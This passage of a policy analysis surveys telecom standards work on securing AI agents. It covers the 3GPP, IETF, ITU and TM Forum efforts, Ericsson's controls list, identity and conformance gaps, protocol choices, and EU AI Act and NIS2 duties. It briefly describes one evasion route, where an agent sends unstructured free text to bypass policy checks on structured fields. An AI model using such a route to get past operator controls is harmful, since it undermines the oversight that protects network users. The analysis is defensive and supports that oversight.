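3GPP is now studying AI agents as it prepares for 6G. According to *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), the current Release 20 is the study phase for 6G, and Release 21 will begin the normative specifications. One of the study reports, TR 22.870, already treats AI agents as entities that understand intents and make decisions together. But Ferrag and colleagues conclude that 3GPP, ETSI, the IETF and the ITU have not yet defined a unified architecture for agents.

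This timing matters because many of the operators' first agents will run on 5G networks, before any 6G specification can bind them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core standards, has several drafts on agents. Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of agreement. According to NGMN, the IETF is exploring how to extend existing identity standards to agents. The standards include OAuth, which many services use to grant limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. In June 2026 the IETF approved an exploratory meeting on agent communication that may lead to a working group.

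The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has the longest list of projects. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 work items on the security and trust of agents. The items include security requirements for agents, a framework for agents' calls to tools and other agents, methods for evaluating agents' security, and guidelines for agents in 5G and 6G networks. A project called ATHENA covers "telco-grade" identity, including delegation from one agent to another.

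Together these would cover most of a standard model. But the study group established 17 of the 25 items only at its June 2026 meeting. By the end of that meeting it had approved none, and only one, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had reached the formal step before approval. NGMN's appendix surveys many standards bodies but does not mention this study group, so it missed relevant work, though not a finished standard that would have closed the gap.

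### Guides and advice

TM Forum has done the most telecom-specific work on agent security. NGMN cites two TM Forum guides, GB1087, which covers the security of agents' interactions, and IG1463, which lists security risks of agents in autonomous networks. In March, TM Forum (2026) launched a project to define guardrails and a common machine-readable policy language. If the invented operator wrote "no restart while the cell carries traffic" in such a language, it could give the same rule to gates from different suppliers.

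In June, TM Forum updated its reference architecture with sample code and control points where operators can enforce guardrails on agents. A proof of concept described in TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy* combines identity, policy, observability and evidence so that an operator can verify who acted, limit what they may do and prove what happened. The same team is proposing further guides on agent governance, which suggests that TM Forum's members don't regard the existing guides as complete.

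The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general guidance that telecom bodies adapt. TM Forum's *Want to future proof your telecom network* explains that the forum's agent-security workstream extends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft that applies this framework to AI. Companies can use such guidance without waiting for a telecom standard, but following it doesn't get an agent certified.

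Ericsson's ten considerations show how far advice can go. It takes them from the list of agent risks that OWASP published in December 2025:

- Give agents the least autonomy and privilege that their tasks need.
- Don't use agents where the job doesn't call for them.
- Adopt zero trust.
- Encrypt agents' channels and give each agent its own credentials.
- Stop agents from automatically storing their own output as trusted memory.
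- Monitor what agents do.
- Require human approval for high-impact actions and changes of goal.
- Sign prompts, tool definitions and the files that describe components.
- Keep inventories of software and AI components.
- Include agents in the programme against insider threats.

This would have helped the invented operator, whose first design had no approval step for any change. But the list doesn't define "high-impact". One operator could require approval to restart a cell that serves 400 phones, another could let the agent restart it alone, and both could claim to follow the advice.

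### The claim judged part by part

| Part of the model | What exists | Status | Gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed attackers | O-RAN threat analysis; TM Forum's list of agent risks; GSMA's playbook | Published; guidance; not yet published | Large: no common list of attackers that an agent must withstand |
| Trust boundaries | 3GPP and O-RAN interfaces; NGMN's four interface types | Specifications; advice | Partial: components have boundaries, but the text passing between agents doesn't |
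| Agent identity | General identity standards; IETF and ITU work on agents | In use; drafts | Modest within one operator, large between companies |
| Required controls | ETSI's baseline for AI; TM Forum's guides; Ericsson's ten considerations | Specification; guidance; advice | Partial: much agreement, but no binding minimum for agents that change networks |
| Conformance test | Security tests for network equipment; TM Forum's governance certification | In use; launched in October 2026 | Large: no agreed test of an agent under attack |

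The identity gap is smaller than some of the debate suggests, because operators can identify agents largely with existing tools. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports NIST's view that established identity standards are the foundation for secure agent protocols. NIST is concerned that companies rushing to deploy agents will go back to shared credentials, permanent tokens and overly broad access. NGMN's project leads told Fierce Network that agent identities are "table stakes" for multi-agent systems in live networks, though not for every proof of concept, and that NGMN doesn't know how widely operators have introduced them.

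In its terms of reference for a new group on trust and identity, the ITU agrees that existing frameworks are a strong foundation. But it says they were designed for people and static services, so they don't fully cover agents that delegate to one another or need continuous reassessment. The two positions are compatible. The invented operator could give its four agents separate, short-lived credentials today, but it would have to negotiate with the vendor over how to recognise the support agent's authority.

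Companies are converging on similar controls without a binding standard. Biometric Update describes a proof of concept by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which an agent reads contracts and turns them into network access policies. The system tests each policy in a dry run before it goes live, asks a person to approve high-risk identity changes and introduces the policy gradually. The team also feeds the agent conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses. Much of this resembles the propose-commit split. A standard would make such steps mandatory and define which changes need them.

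The most serious gap is the lack of a conformance test, without which an operator can't verify a supplier's claims about the other four parts. Accredited laboratories already test telecom network equipment against published security requirements, under a scheme run by GSMA and 3GPP. Agents are harder to test this way, because the same input can produce different actions and a new model version may behave differently from the one that passed.

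TM Forum's new certification assesses an operator's organisation, measuring its maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*. Operators must show evidence of their policies, people, processes and platform controls, so an assessor might well notice a missing gate. But the announcement describes no fixed set of attacks and no pass mark for an agent. In July 2026, TM Forum and Mauritius Telecom were still defining the controls and criteria for a separate certification for running AI models as a service.

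There is a need for evidence that operators' AI is trustworthy. TM Forum reports that in a survey of 130 decision-makers at 130 operators, 72% (about 94) called their AI trustworthy and 14% (about 18) could prove it. TM Forum has an interest in this result because it offers certification, and the figures concern AI in general rather than agents that control networks.

Telecom therefore lacks a standard security model for agents, if that means a single set of requirements against which an operator could test a product. But published advice already contains the material for one, including recommendations to limit privileges and require approval for high-impact actions. The lack of a standard doesn't excuse an operator that lets agents use its restart tool without approval.

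### A telecom protocol or a general one?

Standards bodies also disagree about whether agents in telecom need their own protocols. GSMA's *AI Agents Transforming the Telecom Landscape* argues for "telecom-aware" protocols that go beyond basic messages. These would account for service quality and continuity, manage network resources for each task, and support groups of agents spread across phones, networks and services. A general protocol can deliver a restart command securely, but it doesn't define whether phones must move elsewhere first.

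One argument for general standards is that they have more users and reviewers than a separate telecom protocol would. Banks, cloud companies and equipment vendors already use A2A and MCP, and their security researchers look for flaws in them. If the telecom protocol were an independent copy of A2A, its maintainers would also have to transfer every security fix. If they took ten weeks to adopt a fix, attackers could study the published version during that time and use the flaw against operators.

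Telefónica and Nokia have tested the general protocols A2A and MCP on a telecom task. RCR Wireless News' *Telefónica on making Open Gateway APIs agent-ready* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which an agent assesses the risk of fraud. A bank's developers now have to call separate services for SIM swaps, device swaps and roaming, then write their own logic to combine the answers. With A2A and MCP, an agent can find and combine the services itself. Alex Harmand of Telefónica said that this is already technically viable, but that agents should never be "self-authorizing entities". He said commercial use would require strong authentication and authorisation for agents, enforceable policies, audits, and clear rules on privacy and consent.

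The trial is good evidence that general protocols can carry requests for network information. It is weaker evidence about radio control, where a wrong action can cut off service to a stadium within seconds.

Extending a general protocol may satisfy both sides. NGMN wants a single, widely adopted approach, and it regards TM Forum's A2A-T as less divisive because A2A-T uses A2A's own extension mechanism. A2A would handle identity, encryption and task progress, while the extension would add fields for the cell, the action and its limits. Security fixes to A2A would then reach telecom users directly.

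The extension has to be compulsory for dangerous tasks, though. If an agent could claim not to support it and send the RAN agent free text instead, an attacker could avoid every check on the structured fields. The operator should reject any request to change the network that doesn't use those fields.

### What EU law requires

EU law gives operators duties whether or not a technical standard exists. In a June 2025 white paper, GSMA expected human-oversight duties under the AI Act to apply from August 2026. That was the legal date at the time, and TM Forum still gave it in June 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure,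 and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The shortage of conformance tests therefore extends beyond telecom.

Not every network agent will be high-risk. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. Its recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire-alarm controller in a data centre fits this description. An agent that adjusts antennas to improve coverage may not, but it could if the operator also relied on it to protect emergency calls.

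If an agent qualifies as high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and must meet requirements for logging, robustness and cybersecurity. An operator that uses the agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An operator that builds a high-risk agent for its own network also takes on the provider's duties.

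Operators already have other legal duties. The General Data Protection Regulation requires the invented operator to protect the personal details in its tickets, so the operator would be responsible for preventing the diagnosis agent from sending them to the vendor without a legal basis. The NIS2 Directive, which takes effect through national laws, requires operators of public networks to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to control access to their systems.

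NIS2 also requires operators to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. A nationwide outage caused by the core agent would count as significant even if nobody had attacked the agent. The early warning must state, where applicable, whether the operator suspects a malicious act. To determine this within a day, the invented operator would need a log that connects the failed sessions to the core agent's command, and the command to the ticket or alarm that led to it.
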